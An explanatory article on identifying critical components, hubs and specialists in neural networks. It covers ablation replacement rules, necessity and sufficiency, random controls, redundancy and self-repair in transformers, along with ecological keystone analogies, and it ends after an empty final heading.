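# How critical components, hubs and specialists are told apart in neural networks

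## What critical components, hubs and specialists are

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of numbers, called weights. Training adjusts the weights on examples until the outputs are right. Large language models, the networks behind chatbots, have billions of weights. Researchers can switch off part of a trained network and measure what the rest can still do. Removing any one part usually changes little, but there are a few parts whose removal does serious harm, sometimes to abilities with no obvious connection. Researchers call these parts critical components.

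Researchers also identify hubs, which have unusually many or unusually strong connections, and specialists, which serve one kind of input or one task. Critical components, hubs and specialists might overlap heavily, since a part with many connections looks like one the network could not do without. If they do, researchers could look for critical components by counting connections or recording activity, which is usually much less work than removing every part in turn. Researchers can only test for this overlap if they assign each label using a separate measurement.

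### Inside a transformer

Most language models are transformers. A transformer takes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each position outputs a probability for every possible next token. Each position has its own vector, called the residual stream, which passes from the first layer to the last. In a large model, this vector is a list of several thousand numbers. Each layer computes something from the vector and adds the result to it, so later layers can use what an early layer added unless a layer in between cancels it.

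A layer usually has two blocks. The first contains attention heads, which move information between positions: a head gives each position up to the current one a weight, averages what it reads there according to those weights, and adds the result to the current position's vector. The other block, the multilayer perceptron or MLP, works on each position separately and consists of neurons. In the simplest design a neuron takes a weighted sum of the entries in the residual stream and passes it through a nonlinear function, which yields a single number, the neuron's activation. The neuron then adds a fixed vector, scaled by that number, back to the stream. Leaving out some rescaling steps, a layer turns its input x into x″ as follows:

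x′ = x + Σ_h head_h(x)

x″ = x′ + Σ_i a_i(x′) · w_i

Here head_h(x) is the output of attention head h, a_i is the activation of neuron i, and w_i is the vector that neuron i adds. Components are easy to remove because their outputs are summed. Setting a_i to zero deletes one term, and the model still runs end to end on the remaining terms.

Some transformers have many alternative MLP blocks in a layer instead of one. These blocks are called experts, and a small router picks a few of them for each token.

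Depending on the paper, "neuron" can mean a channel inside the MLP block or a single entry of the residual stream. The distinction matters because an MLP neuron writes to the stream in only one layer, whereas every layer can read and change a given entry of the stream. A *component* is anything an experimenter can remove on its own. The term covers weights, neurons, heads, experts and learned features, which are directions in activation space found by a separate training procedure. Ideally, each of these directions matches a recognisable concept.

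To say what a removal did, one needs a measure of performance. Accuracy is the share of questions the model gets right, and one reads it against chance, which is 25% on questions with four options. Perplexity measures how well the model predicts running text. For a text of N tokens it is

perplexity = exp( −(1/N) Σ_t log p(token t, given the tokens before it) )

and lower is better. A model that is certain of every correct token scores 1, and a model that spreads its guesses evenly over a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens scores 50,000. Perplexity has no ceiling, while accuracy bottoms out near chance, so the same ruined model can lose 40 points on one measure and get a thousand times worse on the other.

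### Damage, position and selectivity

To ablate a component is to cancel its contribution, by replacing its activation with zero, with an average, or with the value it took on some other input. The loss of performance that follows is the damage, and it always belongs to a stated task and metric:

damage = performance of the intact model − performance of the ablated model

Damage is the drop in a task score after ablation, with the sign reversed for perplexity. A critical component is a component, or a set of components removed together, whose ablation causes large damage on at least one task. A keystone component is a critical component whose ablation damages many unrelated abilities, far out of proportion to its share of the network. In 2026 work on language models, the word refers to small sets of neurons whose joint removal disables a model.

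A hub is defined by its position in a graph, which is a set of nodes joined by links. Pessoa (2014), in *Understanding brain networks and brain organization*, treats brain regions as nodes and defines a region's degree as its number of connections. A hub is a region of high degree, for instance one standard deviation above the mean. He distinguishes provincial hubs, which are central within one cluster of regions, from connector hubs, which link clusters to each other. He expects lesions of peripheral regions to cause fairly specific deficits and lesions of hubs to affect behaviour much more. This expectation infers the effects of damage from the brain's wiring, and in artificial networks an experimenter can test the inference component by component.

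A component is a hub only relative to a particular graph, and a system can usually be drawn as more than one graph. Krishna (2003), in *Formation and Destruction of Autocatalytic Sets in an Evolving Network Model*, gives the example of the metabolism of the bacterium *E. coli*, which can be drawn with either reactions or chemical substances as the nodes. Each graph leaves out information that the other keeps. In a neural network, the links can stand for weights (structural connectivity), correlated activity (functional connectivity) or the measured effect of one component on another (causal connectivity). These kinds of connectivity can differ. Pessoa notes that two brain regions can have strongly correlated signals even where the anatomical connection between them is weak.

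"Specialist" has two senses that are easy to confuse. A component has response selectivity if it is active mainly on one class, language or task, and causal selectivity if ablating it harms mainly that class, language or task. An experimenter can establish response selectivity by observing the intact network, but must ablate the component to establish causal selectivity. For example, a neuron might fire only on French text but add a vector to the residual stream that has no effect downstream.

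### An invented example

A component can be a hub, a specialist and critical all at once, but having one of these properties doesn't guarantee having another. Suppose a model answers four-option questions on arithmetic and on French grammar and gets 90% right on both. The model, its components K, H and S, and all the figures below are invented.

| Component removed | Its links | Active on | Arithmetic | French |
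|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 90% | 90% |
| K | one input, one output | both tasks | 25% | 25% |
| H | many, with a duplicate elsewhere | both tasks | 89% | 89% |
| S | a few | French only | 90% | 55% |

As far as two tasks can show, K is a keystone component, even though its two links make it about as far from being a hub as a working component can be. Two links are enough for this if everything later depends on a signal that only K carries. Ranking components by number of links would have put H first and missed K.

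Removing H lowers performance by one point because its duplicate still does the same work. Pessoa would call this redundancy, in which identical parts perform the same function, as distinct from degeneracy, in which parts with different structures can produce the same result. In either case, removing one component at a time would hide H's contribution. Removing H and its duplicate together might lower performance far more, but the table doesn't show whether it would.

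S is a specialist in both senses. It is also critical, because removing it causes a large loss of 35 points, but it is not a keystone, because the removal doesn't affect arithmetic. If French had stayed at 90% after the removal, S would still have response selectivity but no causal selectivity.

The literature also uses "hub" loosely, for a component that several tasks share. K, which has two links, is a hub in this sense. Pessoa uses a separate word, "pluripotent", for a structure that serves many functions. This distinction is useful because "hubs are critical" is nearly true by definition if a hub is something that many tasks need, but can be false if "hub" refers to connections.

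### The starfish and the index

The word "keystone" comes from ecology, where it also grew out of a removal experiment. In *Food Web Complexity and Species Diversity*, Paine (1966) describes keeping the predatory starfish *Pisaster ochraceus* off a piece of shoreline at Mukkaw Bay in Washington State from June 1963 on. The piece was about eight metres long and two metres high, and he left the stretch next to it alone as a control. By September, barnacles occupied 60 to 80% of the available space in the cleared area, and by the following June, small mussels and goose-necked barnacles were crowding them out. Most of the algae had disappeared or were disappearing, and the chitons and larger limpets had moved away. The number of species fell from 15 to 8, while the control area looked the same as before.

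Two details of the experiment also bear on neural networks. Removing the starfish displaced a sponge and the sea slug that browses on it, although the starfish eats neither, so the harm reached species with no direct link to the starfish. A predatory snail that also eats barnacles became 10 to 20 times denser in the cleared area without any apparent effect on diversity, so even a large increase in a partial substitute did not make up for the loss.

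Lafferty and Suchanek (2016) note in *Revisiting Paine's 1966 Sea Star Removal Experiment* that Paine introduced the term "keystone" only in a follow-up note in 1969, yet 22% of the papers citing his 1966 article cite it for the keystone concept. The name refers to the central stone that keeps an arch from crumbling (*The Man Whose Dynasty Changed Ecology*, Scientific American).

Lafferty and Suchanek's more serious correction is that Paine counted only species that occupy the rock surface itself. Mussel beds shelter many other species, and at nearby Tatoosh Island the total is about 45 where the starfish is present and over 300 where it is absent. Removing the starfish therefore lowers diversity among the species Paine counted but raises the total. Paine had said what he was counting, but few of those who cited him repeated it. Measurements of damage in a neural network also depend on what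 is measured, so a claim that a component is critical means little unless we know the task and the metric.

For years ecologists used "keystone" without an operational definition. Mills, Soule and Doak (1993), in *The Keystone-Species Concept in Ecology and Conservation*, describe the usual meaning as a species whose loss would precipitate many further extinctions. Power, Tilman and colleagues (1996), in *Challenges in the Quest for Keystones*, then proposed a measure, community importance, which is the change in some trait of the community per unit change in a species' abundance. Small changes in abundance are hard to study in the field, so for the common case in which an ecologist removes the species entirely they give

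CI = [(t_N − t_D) / t_N] · (1/p)

where t_N is the trait in the intact community (the number of species, say, or the amount of plant growth), t_D is the same trait after the deletion, and p is the proportional abundance of the species before the deletion, in most cases its biomass relative to that of all the other species. The first factor is the proportional loss. Dividing by p asks how large the loss is for a species of that size.

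If a species' effect is proportional to its abundance, its CI is 1, or −1 if the trait rises after the species is removed. A keystone species has a CI with an absolute value much greater than 1, which distinguishes it from a species that is merely abundant. In a hypothetical forest, a tree makes up 60% of the biomass, and removing it cuts plant growth by 60%. Its effect is large, but its CI is only 1. A predator that makes up 1% of the biomass, and whose removal halves the number of species, has a CI of 50. Power and colleagues call species like the tree dominant, and include giant kelp, prairie grass and reef-building corals in this group.

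They add a second condition, that the total effect must be large. A cold virus that made wildebeests sneeze might have an effect far out of proportion to its tiny biomass and still not be a keystone, whereas a distemper virus that killed lions might be one. They think it is premature to set a numerical threshold for either condition.

In a neural network, the second condition decides nearly every case. Suppose the invented model has 100,000 components of equal size, so that p is 0.00001 for each. Removing K lowers accuracy from 90% to 25%, which gives K a CI of about 72,000. Removing H lowers accuracy by only one point, but H still has a CI of about 1,100, also much greater than 1. In a network with so many parts, almost any detectable damage is disproportionate, so a high ratio alone does not justify calling a component a keystone. The absolute damage must also be large and, under the definition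 above, must extend across unrelated tasks. The index does not check for damage across tasks because it is computed for one trait at a time.

### Keystone nodes in a graph

One can also try to define a keystone from the graph alone, without measuring performance. Jain and Krishna did this in *Graph Theory and the Evolution of Autocatalytic Networks* for a model of chemical evolution, where each node is a kind of molecule and a link from j to i means that j catalyzes i. An autocatalytic set is a group of nodes in which every node has at least one incoming link from within the group, so the group can sustain its own growth. The core of a graph is the part of its dominant autocatalytic set that consists of closed loops and drives the growth of the rest.

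Write C for the graph and C − i for what remains after deleting node i and all its links. The core overlap Ov(C, C − i) is the number of links that the two cores have in common. Node i is a keystone node if C has a core and

Ov(C, C − i) = 0

The deletion leaves either no core or a different core that shares no links with the old one.

When the core is a single loop, every node on it is a keystone node, with just one incoming and one outgoing link within that loop. K in the example above is wired this way. Keystone nodes become less likely as the core gains more pathways, and one of the more richly linked graphs that Jain and Krishna draw has none. In their model, extra connections tend to make the loss of any single node less damaging.

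They also simulated the effects of such losses. At each step, the simulation deleted one of the least populated nodes and replaced it with a randomly linked one. Out of 1.55 million steps, 701 drove more than half of the species extinct. In 136 of these, the loss of a keystone node left no autocatalytic set, and all 136 started from a graph whose core had only simple loops. These keystone nodes were all among the least populated, so a small population did not mean that a node was dispensable.

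Jain and Krishna remark that other dynamical systems may need other definitions, and a transformer is a clear case. In a single forward pass, the run from input to output, information moves only from earlier layers to later ones. A graph of the components in that pass has no closed loops, so it has no core. By this test it also has no keystone nodes, even if ablating a component would cause great damage.

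## Removing a component and measuring the damage

Damage is a simple subtraction, but the result depends on several choices the experimenter makes beforehand. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) compared the methods of seven earlier studies and found that no two were the same.

### The steps of an experiment

The experimenter first chooses whether to remove a whole component or just one connection between two components, called an edge. Cutting an edge directly changes only the receiving component's input, so the effect is easier to trace than when a whole component is removed and every later layer receives the altered value.

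The experimenter next chooses what to put in the component's place. Later layers compute with whatever they receive, so removing a component means replacing its output with some value, even if that value is zero. The experimenter also chooses the inputs and whether to replace the output at every token position or only at some. The model then runs on each input twice, once intact and once with the replacement. Finally, the experimenter repeats the procedure on other components as controls, since removing almost any component does some harm.

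For a loss, meaning a measure of error where higher is worse, the subtraction runs the other way round, so the damage from ablating component A is

Δ(A) = E_x[ loss of M_A on x ] − E_x[ loss of M on x ]

where M is the intact model, M_A is the same model with A ablated, and E_x is the average over the chosen inputs. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, score both models against the intact model's own predictions instead of the correct answers. Damage in their sense includes any change in the output, even a change for the better.

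The choice of metric can decide whether a component looks important. A transformer computes its next-token probabilities from scores called logits, one for each possible token. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, trust the logit difference most, which is the logit of the right answer minus that of a wrong one. Components add their outputs together, so a component tends to shift the logit difference by a fixed amount. The same shift may change the probability of the right answer by 1 percentage point or 40, depending on the logit difference before the shift. Accuracy is coarser still, because it changes only when an answer switches between right and wrong. If many components contribute to a task, removing one may change no answers, while removing another that is no more important changes many. The logit difference can also mislead, because when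 the model favours the wrong answer, indiscriminate damage evens out the logits and looks like an improvement.

### What to put in the component's place

Write a(x) for the component's activation on input x. The common rules differ only in what they substitute for it.

| Rule | Replacement for a(x) | What the damage measures |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | Loss of everything the component adds, including any constant part |
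| Mean | E[a(X′)], the average over a dataset | Loss of what varies from input to input |
| Resample | a(x′), for an unrelated input x′ drawn at random | The same loss, plus the effect of wrong information |
| Counterfactual | a(π(x)), where π(x) is x with a chosen detail changed | Loss of information about that detail |
| Optimal | a*, the constant with the lowest expected loss | The loss that remains under the best possible constant |

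Counterfactual ablation is a form of activation patching, which means copying activations from one run into another. Heimersheim and Nanda give the example of a model that completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". The experimenter first runs the model on "The Louvre is in" and saves the activations, then runs it on the Colosseum prompt, overwrites one component with its saved value, and checks whether the output moves from "Rome" towards "Paris". Both prompts are English sentences about where a landmark is, so a component that handles only English grammar should have similar activations in both, and overwriting it should change little. To find the components that store the language, the experimenter would patch from an Italian version of the sentence.

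Because a counterfactual test compares two prompts, whatever a component contributes equally to both cancels out, even if the model could not produce a sentence without it. The test could therefore entirely miss a keystone component that serves all text in the same way.

Li and Janson designed optimal ablation to answer a different question: how well could the model have done on this task without any information from the component? They replace the activation with

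a* = argmin_a E_x[ loss( M(x; a), M(x) ) ]

where M(x; a) is the model's output on x with the component fixed at a. The resulting damage can't exceed that of zero, mean or resample ablation, and the proof is short. Call the expected loss at a fixed value g(a). Zero ablation gives g(0), mean ablation gives g at the mean, and resampling gives an average of g over the values drawn. None of these can be lower than the minimum of g. Counterfactual ablation falls outside the proof because its replacement still depends on x and may pass on useful information about it.

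No formula gives a* directly, so researchers search for it. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, starts at the mean and takes up to 1,000 steps of gradient descent, adjusting the value at each step to lower the loss. Each component or set needs its own search, so this method takes much more computation than substituting zero.

### A neuron that is almost constant

Zero and mean ablation can give opposite results for the same neuron. Take an invented MLP neuron whose activation is 4.9 on half the inputs and 5.1 on the other half, in a model that chooses between two answers. Each unit of activation adds 0.8 to the logit difference, and the rest of the model contributes −1:

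logit difference = −1 + 0.8 · a

| Condition | Activation | Logit difference | Probability of right answer | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 4.9 or 5.1 | 2.92 or 3.08 | 95% or 96% | 100% |
| Zero ablation | 0 | −1 | 27% | 0% |
| Mean ablation | 5 | 3 | 95% | 100% |

Zero ablation lowers accuracy by 100 points, so the model can't do this task without the constant that the neuron's mean activation of 5 adds to the residual stream. Mean ablation keeps that constant. It doesn't lower accuracy and changes the logit difference by only 0.08, so the neuron passes on almost nothing about the input. An engineer could delete the neuron and permanently add five times its output vector to the residual stream, and the model would behave almost exactly as before. Whether the neuron is critical depends on whether "removing" it includes removing the constant, so a claim that a neuron is critical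 has to state the replacement rule along with the task and metric.

Miller and colleagues found the same disagreement in a tiny transformer compiled from a known program rather than trained. At each position, the program outputs the share of earlier characters that are the letter x. One connection carries only positional information, which is the same for every input. Zero ablation destroys that information, so the connection counts as necessary, but resampling replaces it with an identical copy and does no damage. Earlier researchers had tested three automatic search methods on this model and concluded that none fully recovered the correct set of connections. However, that set was defined using zero ablation, while the searches used resampling. When the correct set was defined using resampling and all three methods scored individual connections, each method recovered it perfectly.

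In trained models, the disagreement between zero and mean ablation depends on how far the average activations are from zero. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) ablated the 1% of units most associated with each grammatical phenomenon it tested, once by setting their activations to zero and once by setting them to their means. In Llama, Falcon, Phi, DeepSeek and Mistral models, average activations were tiny, and the accuracy drops from the two methods correlated at 0.988 or more. The correlation was 0.541 in GPT-2, where average activations are often clearly different from zero. *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models* (2026) found that the two methods also have similar effects when applied to weights. Replacing weights with their overall mean changed the model's predictions by nearly the same amount as replacing them with zero, because the mean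 was tiny compared with the weights.

### Activations outside the normal range

Later layers learn to process the activations that occur during training. If an ablation supplies a value or combination of values that never occurs there, those layers may produce nonsense, and performance falls for a reason unrelated to what the component contributed. Li and Janson distinguish deletion, which is the loss of the information the component carried, from spoofing, which is the harm caused by whatever the ablation puts in its place. A spoofed model may treat the input as if it were a different one, or receive conflicting signals that no training input produced.

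Every simple replacement rule can have this problem. Zero is far outside the range of the neuron in the example above. The mean can also be an unusual value. If a neuron's activations cluster around 2 and 8, for example, it hardly ever takes their average of 5. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) gives the same warning about both rules and compares them with counterfactual ablation. A resampled activation is a normal value for the neuron, but it may be inconsistent with the rest of the network, which is still processing the original input.

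Pochinkov, Pasero and Shibayama, in *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads*, proposed peak ablation, which uses the neuron's most common activation. They sort its activations into narrow bins and take the midpoint of the fullest one. Their neurons are entries of the vectors inside attention heads, just before the head's final projection. In the language model Mistral 7B, they ablated a random half of these neurons and measured how often the model's top guess for the next token was right:

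| Replacement | Accuracy, Mistral 7B |
|---|---|
| None | 60.1% |
| Peak | 51.3% |
| Mean | 49.7% |
| Zero | 48.0% |
| Resampled from random or generated text | 18% to 27% |

Removing the same number of neurons lowers performance by 9 to 42 points, depending on what replaces their activations. Much of the largest drop must come from the replacement values rather than the loss of information, since peak ablation also removes everything the neurons would have passed to later layers about the input, yet causes a smaller drop. Resampling from ordinary sentences might do less damage, however, because random characters and tokens are a harsher source than natural text. Peak ablation isn't always the least damaging method. Peak, mean and zero ablation were statistically indistinguishable in a vision transformer, and with 90% of neurons removed from the text model RoBERTa, zero ablation gave better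 accuracy than peak.

Li and Janson estimated how much of the damage from ablating a single component is due to spoofing. They tested GPT-2 small on indirect object identification (IOI), where the model has to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to" with the right name. For the median attention head or MLP block, the damage under optimal ablation was 11.1% of the damage under zero ablation, 17.7% of that under resampling and 33.0% of that under mean ablation. They attribute all of the extra damage under the other three methods to spoofing, because the optimal constant gives the model no more information about the input than the other replacements do.

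That argument holds if the question is about information. But some of the excess damage comes from cases like the almost constant neuron, where zero ablation removes a constant the model uses. That damage is real for someone who plans to delete the component and change nothing else.

### Necessity and sufficiency

Removal experiments test necessity: take the components away and performance falls. A different experiment keeps only the chosen components, ablates everything else and checks whether performance survives, which tests sufficiency. For a set S of components,

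S is necessary if performance(S ablated) is far below performance(intact)

S is sufficient if performance(all but S ablated) is close to performance(intact)

Necessity and sufficiency do not imply each other. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate this with a component C that reads from A and B. If C needs the right signal from both, A and B are each necessary, but neither is sufficient alone. If C needs the right signal from either one, each is sufficient, and removing just one has no effect. Transformers contain attention heads related in this second way, and some of them take over only after another has failed.

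The two scores can differ widely in real models. In the zero-ablation check of *Beyond Transfer Accuracy* (2026), a 3-billion-parameter Llama model kept about 70% of its accuracy when every attention head outside one comparison set was switched off. It lost only 5.6% of its accuracy when just that set was removed. The heads in the set were largely sufficient but hardly necessary, perhaps because other heads duplicate their work or because switching off the rest also removed some interference.

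Activation patching can run in either direction. Noising copies activations from an altered prompt into a normal run to test necessity. Denoising restores one component's normal activation in a run on the altered prompt and checks whether the right answer returns. Heimersheim and Nanda describe denoising as a test of sufficiency, but it is a weaker test than keeping only that component intact. In their made-up example, a head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer combines the two words and outputs "Prize". Restoring the neuron's activation brings back "Prize", because that activation was saved after the head had copied "Nobel". If the neuron were the only component left intact, its input would lack the information it needs to output "Prize".

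Researchers often call a set of components *the* mechanism for a behaviour after finding that patching the set changes the output. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) argues that this result doesn't show whether the set is necessary or whether other sets would work as well. Calling a component critical means claiming that it is necessary, and keep-only scores and denoising can't establish that by themselves.

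### Controls

A fall in accuracy after an ablation means little until we know what a comparable ablation elsewhere would have done. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, build the comparison into their measure of necessity. They study circuits, sets of components that carry out a particular task, and for each circuit S they draw a random control set of the same size from the rest of the model:

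necessity = [ accuracy(control ablated) − accuracy(S ablated) ] / accuracy(intact)

Suppose a model scores 90% intact, 30% without S and 75% without the control set. Removing S lowers the score by 60 points, but removing the control set also lowers it by 15. The necessity of S is the 45-point difference divided by the intact score of 90, or 0.5. Li and Subramani tested circuits of attention heads and MLP blocks on six tasks in five models, and found clearly positive necessity on every task except Boolean logic.

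Li and Subramani's control sets also contain the same mix of component types as the circuits. In Llama-3.2-3B, MLP blocks make up about 4% of the components but as much as 41% of a circuit. An unmatched random sample would consist almost entirely of single attention heads, so the circuit would look special just because it contains whole MLP blocks. They do not match the control sets by layer, although the circuits lie mostly in the later layers.

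*Circuit Condensation* (Senthil Kumar, 2026) reports a control that holds the layer fixed. The study's method shrinks circuits in rounds. Each round ranks the model's edges by estimated importance, cuts the weakest, and trains a small set of added weights until the remaining edges reproduce the original model's output. A cut edge carries the activation from a counterfactual prompt. The method undoes any cut that lowers task accuracy by more than 0.05 or raises perplexity on a mixed set of other texts by more than 5%. Across four tasks and eight models, this left circuits of 3 to 1,976 edges. They were smaller than the circuits from the best method that leaves the weights unchanged in 30 of 32 combinations, by a factor of 8.1 on average. The circuits belong to the retrained models, so they are only indirect evidence about the originals.

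Removing a condensed circuit did far more harm than removing the same number of random edges:

| Task | Intact | Circuit removed | Random edges removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI (two names to choose from) | 0.99 | 0.52 | 0.98 |
| Agreement (singular or plural verb) | 0.74 | 0.22 | 0.62 |
| Induction (continuing a repeated word pair) | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.96 |
| Docstring (naming a Python function's next argument) | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.97 |

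To test the choice of heads, Senthil Kumar replaced each head that fed the final output with another from the same layer. Accuracy fell to chance or below in 30 of the 32 circuits, so the layer and the type of component can't explain the result. But few edges were individually necessary. In the typical circuit, cutting a single edge lowered accuracy by 0.05 or more for only 2.5% to 15% of edges, depending on the task.

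Controls should also match the suspected critical components in output size. Some components write much longer vectors to the residual stream than others, and removing a long vector disturbs the stream more, whatever it encodes. It also changes the rescaling that most transformers apply before each block, which changes the values of everything else in the stream. A fair control therefore includes components that have equally large outputs but that the experimenter does not believe to be critical. If removing those does little harm, output size alone does not explain the damage from removing the suspected critical components. Li and Subramani match on number and type, and Senthil Kumar on number or layer, so large outputs could account for some of the extra damage in both studies.

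An experimenter can also enlarge the random set until it does as much harm as the chosen one. Pochinkov and colleagues found that ablating a random half of Mistral's attention neurons lowered performance by 9 to 12 points, whether they used peak, mean or zero ablation. A handful of components that did as much damage would stand out. Senthil Kumar instead measured how many edges have to stay when edges are cut in random order. For IOI in GPT-2 small, 1,484 of 2,041 edges had to stay, compared with 58 when the cuts followed estimated importance.

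The comparison needs several random draws, because random sets differ in how much damage their removal does. In *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026), removing five random heads from Llama-3.1-8B lowered its score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, by 6.0% on average, with a standard deviation of 5.8. Removing the five heads chosen for their importance to GSM8K lowered the score by 40.6%, far outside that spread. The difference was much smaller for the grammar units described earlier. Mean ablation of the chosen 1% lowered accuracy by 7.88%, while ablating random units lowered it by 5.82%, so most of the drop was not specific to the chosen units.

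### How far results move with the rule

Some findings hardly change with the replacement rule. Ablating those five GSM8K heads reduced performance by 40.6% with zero ablation and 36.3% with mean ablation, a difference smaller than the variation between test samples. Li and Subramani repeated their zero-ablation experiments using mean ablation and reached the same conclusions.

Rankings of components are less stable across ablation methods. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) tests how well single-head damage identifies the backup heads for IOI in GPT-2 small. The score is the probability that a true backup head ranks above a non-backup head, so guessing would score 0.5. It was 0.603 with zero ablation, 0.691 with resample ablation and 0.753 with mean ablation. In Li and Janson's comparison, the ranking by counterfactual-ablation damage correlated at 0.590 with the ranking from zero ablation,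 0.825 with that from mean ablation and 0.907 with that from optimal ablation.

The ablation method affects the keep-only scores of whole circuits most. Kevin Wang and colleagues, who mapped the best-known IOI circuit by hand, reported that it recovered 87% of the full model's logit difference when they mean-ablated everything else. Miller and colleagues tested the same circuit in other reasonable ways. Cutting edges instead of whole components raised the score, in one version to a median well over 100%, where the circuit alone gave the right name a larger lead over the wrong one than the full model did. Resampling and ablating at every token position each lowered the score. Some combinations gave scores below 0%, where the wrong name had the higher logit. Miller and colleagues conclude that the ablation rule partly defines the task. Zero ablation requires the circuit to include whatever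 makes the model predict a name next, while mean ablation supplies that information and tests only the choice between names.

The condensed circuits show the same dependence more starkly. With counterfactual replacement, the selected docstring circuits in Gemma-3-1B, Llama-3.2-3B and Llama-3.2-1B score between 0.97 and 1.00. When Senthil Kumar filled the cut edges with means, a 64-edge circuit in Gemma-3-1B and a 512-edge circuit in Llama-3.2-3B both scored 0.00, while a 512-edge circuit in Llama-3.2-1B still scored 0.92. The comparison is a little loose because the selected circuits differed in size from these, with medians of 3, 697 and 519 edges in the same order.

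Circuits from models with untouched weights were similarly sensitive when they cut a comparable share of the edges, and those that survived a change of replacement rule generally kept most of the graph. The sensitivity therefore does not seem to come just from these models' training, which adapted them only to counterfactual replacements. It seems to grow with the amount of the network that an experiment replaces. Keep-only tests replace nearly all of it, so they would be the most sensitive. Removing a few components replaces far less, but the choice of replacement can still matter. Li and Janson found a ninefold gap between zero and optimal ablation when removing just one component at a time.

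## Why removing components one at a time misleads

The simplest search for critical components ablates each one in turn and ranks them by damage. Such a ranking also predicts what happens when several components go at once, but only if the damages add up. For two components A and B, the interaction measures how far they are from adding up:

I(A, B) = Δ(A and B) − Δ(A) − Δ(B)

Here Δ is again the damage. The invented figures below, in points of accuracy, show three cases.

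| Relation | A removed | B removed | Both removed | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 10 | 10 | 20 | 0 |
| Duplicates | 0 | 0 | 60 | 60 |
| A restrains B, which is otherwise harmful | 50 | 0 | 0 | −50 |

Two duplicate components both look useless because when one is removed, the other still does the same job. In the last row, A looks critical, yet the model works normally when both components are removed. Components can also interact in groups of three or more, which testing pairs would not reveal. Even testing every pair is impractical in a large model. Llama-3.1-8B, a language model with 8 billion weights, has 458,752 MLP neurons and so about 105 billion pairs.

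### Six neurons that cover for one another

An experimenter can test every combination of components in a small group. Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026) did this for groups of MLP neurons in Llama-3.1-8B in *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*. To find the groups, they estimated each neuron's influence on the model's top prediction for each of ten million prompts and listed the five most influential neurons in each layer. They then linked neurons that appeared together in these lists more often than chance would predict, and split the resulting graph into clusters, which they call communities.

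One community has six neurons in six different layers and handles the word after "an", which has to begin with a vowel sound. To measure damage, Shilov and colleagues compared the model's next-token probabilities before and after ablation using the KL divergence:

KL = Σ_t p(t) · log( p(t) / q(t) )

where p(t) is the intact model's probability for token t and q(t) is the ablated model's. Identical predictions score 0. On randomly chosen prompts ending in "an", zero-ablating all six neurons gave a median KL of 4.99, while ablating six random neurons left most predictions nearly unchanged.

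For the exhaustive test they took 100 prompts on which the community was both necessary and sufficient. In the six layers involved, they switched off every other MLP neuron except four that are influential on a large share of all prompts. They then ran the model with each of the 64 possible subsets of the community. Since each neuron sits in a different layer, the layer number identifies it:

| Community neurons kept | Mean KL |
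|---|---|
| All six | 0.06 |
| Any five | 0.06 to 0.07 |
| Layers 5 and 14 | 0.07 |
| Layers 5 and 12 | about 0.2 |
| All except layers 5 and 14 | 0.65 |
| Layer 14 only | 0.68 |
| All except layers 5, 12 and 14 | 2.20 |
| None | 4.56 |

A search that removed one neuron at a time would have missed all six neurons. The neuron in layer 14 recovers most of the behaviour on its own, yet removing it from the full group changes almost nothing. Shilov and colleagues call this redundant voting, in which neurons contribute unequally to the same outcome but can partly substitute for one another.

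Not every community is redundant. In a seven-neuron community that copies names from earlier in the text, removing a single neuron in layer 23 raised the mean KL from 0.05 to 7.37, so single ablation would find that neuron. Redundancy therefore has to be measured for each group, and it is unclear how common it is in the rest of the model. Communities of up to 128 neurons accounted for at least one layer's contribution on only 10.3% of new prompts, compared with about 3% for shuffled groups.

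### Self-repair

A duplicate can compensate for a missing component without changing its own output. In self-repair, later components change their output within the same forward pass when an earlier one is missing.

The best-known case comes from the IOI circuit that Kevin Wang and colleagues mapped in GPT-2 small in 2022. Three attention heads, the name movers, help write the correct name to the output. *Conditional Co-Ablation* reports that the intact model gives the right name a logit lead of 2.57 over the wrong one, and that ablating all three name movers changes that lead by only 0.28 because eight backup heads compensate. Removing the name movers and the backups together does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects.

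McGrath and colleagues reported similar compensation in 2023 and called it the "Hydra effect". *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) describes a 2024 study by Rushing and Nanda as the most systematic study of self-repair. Rushing and Nanda concluded that self-repair is noisy and unlikely to have a single mechanism. They attributed part of it to the rescaling that transformers apply to the residual stream, and also found late MLP neurons that counteract an earlier head and do so less once that head is removed.

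Newer work offers a direct test for backups. *Conditional Co-Ablation* ablates each candidate u twice, once in the intact model and once after removing a known primary set S, such as the three name movers. The score is the growth in the candidate's effect:

score(u) = effect of ablating u with S removed − effect of ablating u with S present

The effect is the size of the change in the model's output, in either direction. A component that matters equally in both conditions scores zero, however important it is. On the IOI circuit, the chance that a true backup head outranked another head was 0.941, compared with 0.603 to 0.753 for single ablation, depending on the replacement rule. The best of the estimates made on the intact model, which take less compute, reached 0.665.

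The result could have reflected general disruption rather than the loss of these particular heads. To test this, the researchers searched 5,000 random sets of three heads for those that matched the name movers in depth, damage and overall change to the output. Removing the 16 best-matching sets instead identified the backups with a score of only 0.40, slightly worse than guessing. When the researchers removed the name movers but froze the identified heads at their normal outputs, the right name's lead fell sharply, so the repair does depend on the change in those heads' outputs.

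The same work includes a proof that a perfectly dormant backup and a useless component can have the same activation, gradient and single-ablation effect, since neither does anything in the intact model. No score built from those measurements can separate the two, including scores meant to approximate ablation with less compute. The conditional test can separate them, but the experimenter must already know which primary set to remove. Its average precision, which rewards ranking true backups first, was 0.557, so it is less precise at the top of the ranking than 0.941 suggests.

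### Backups or counterweights

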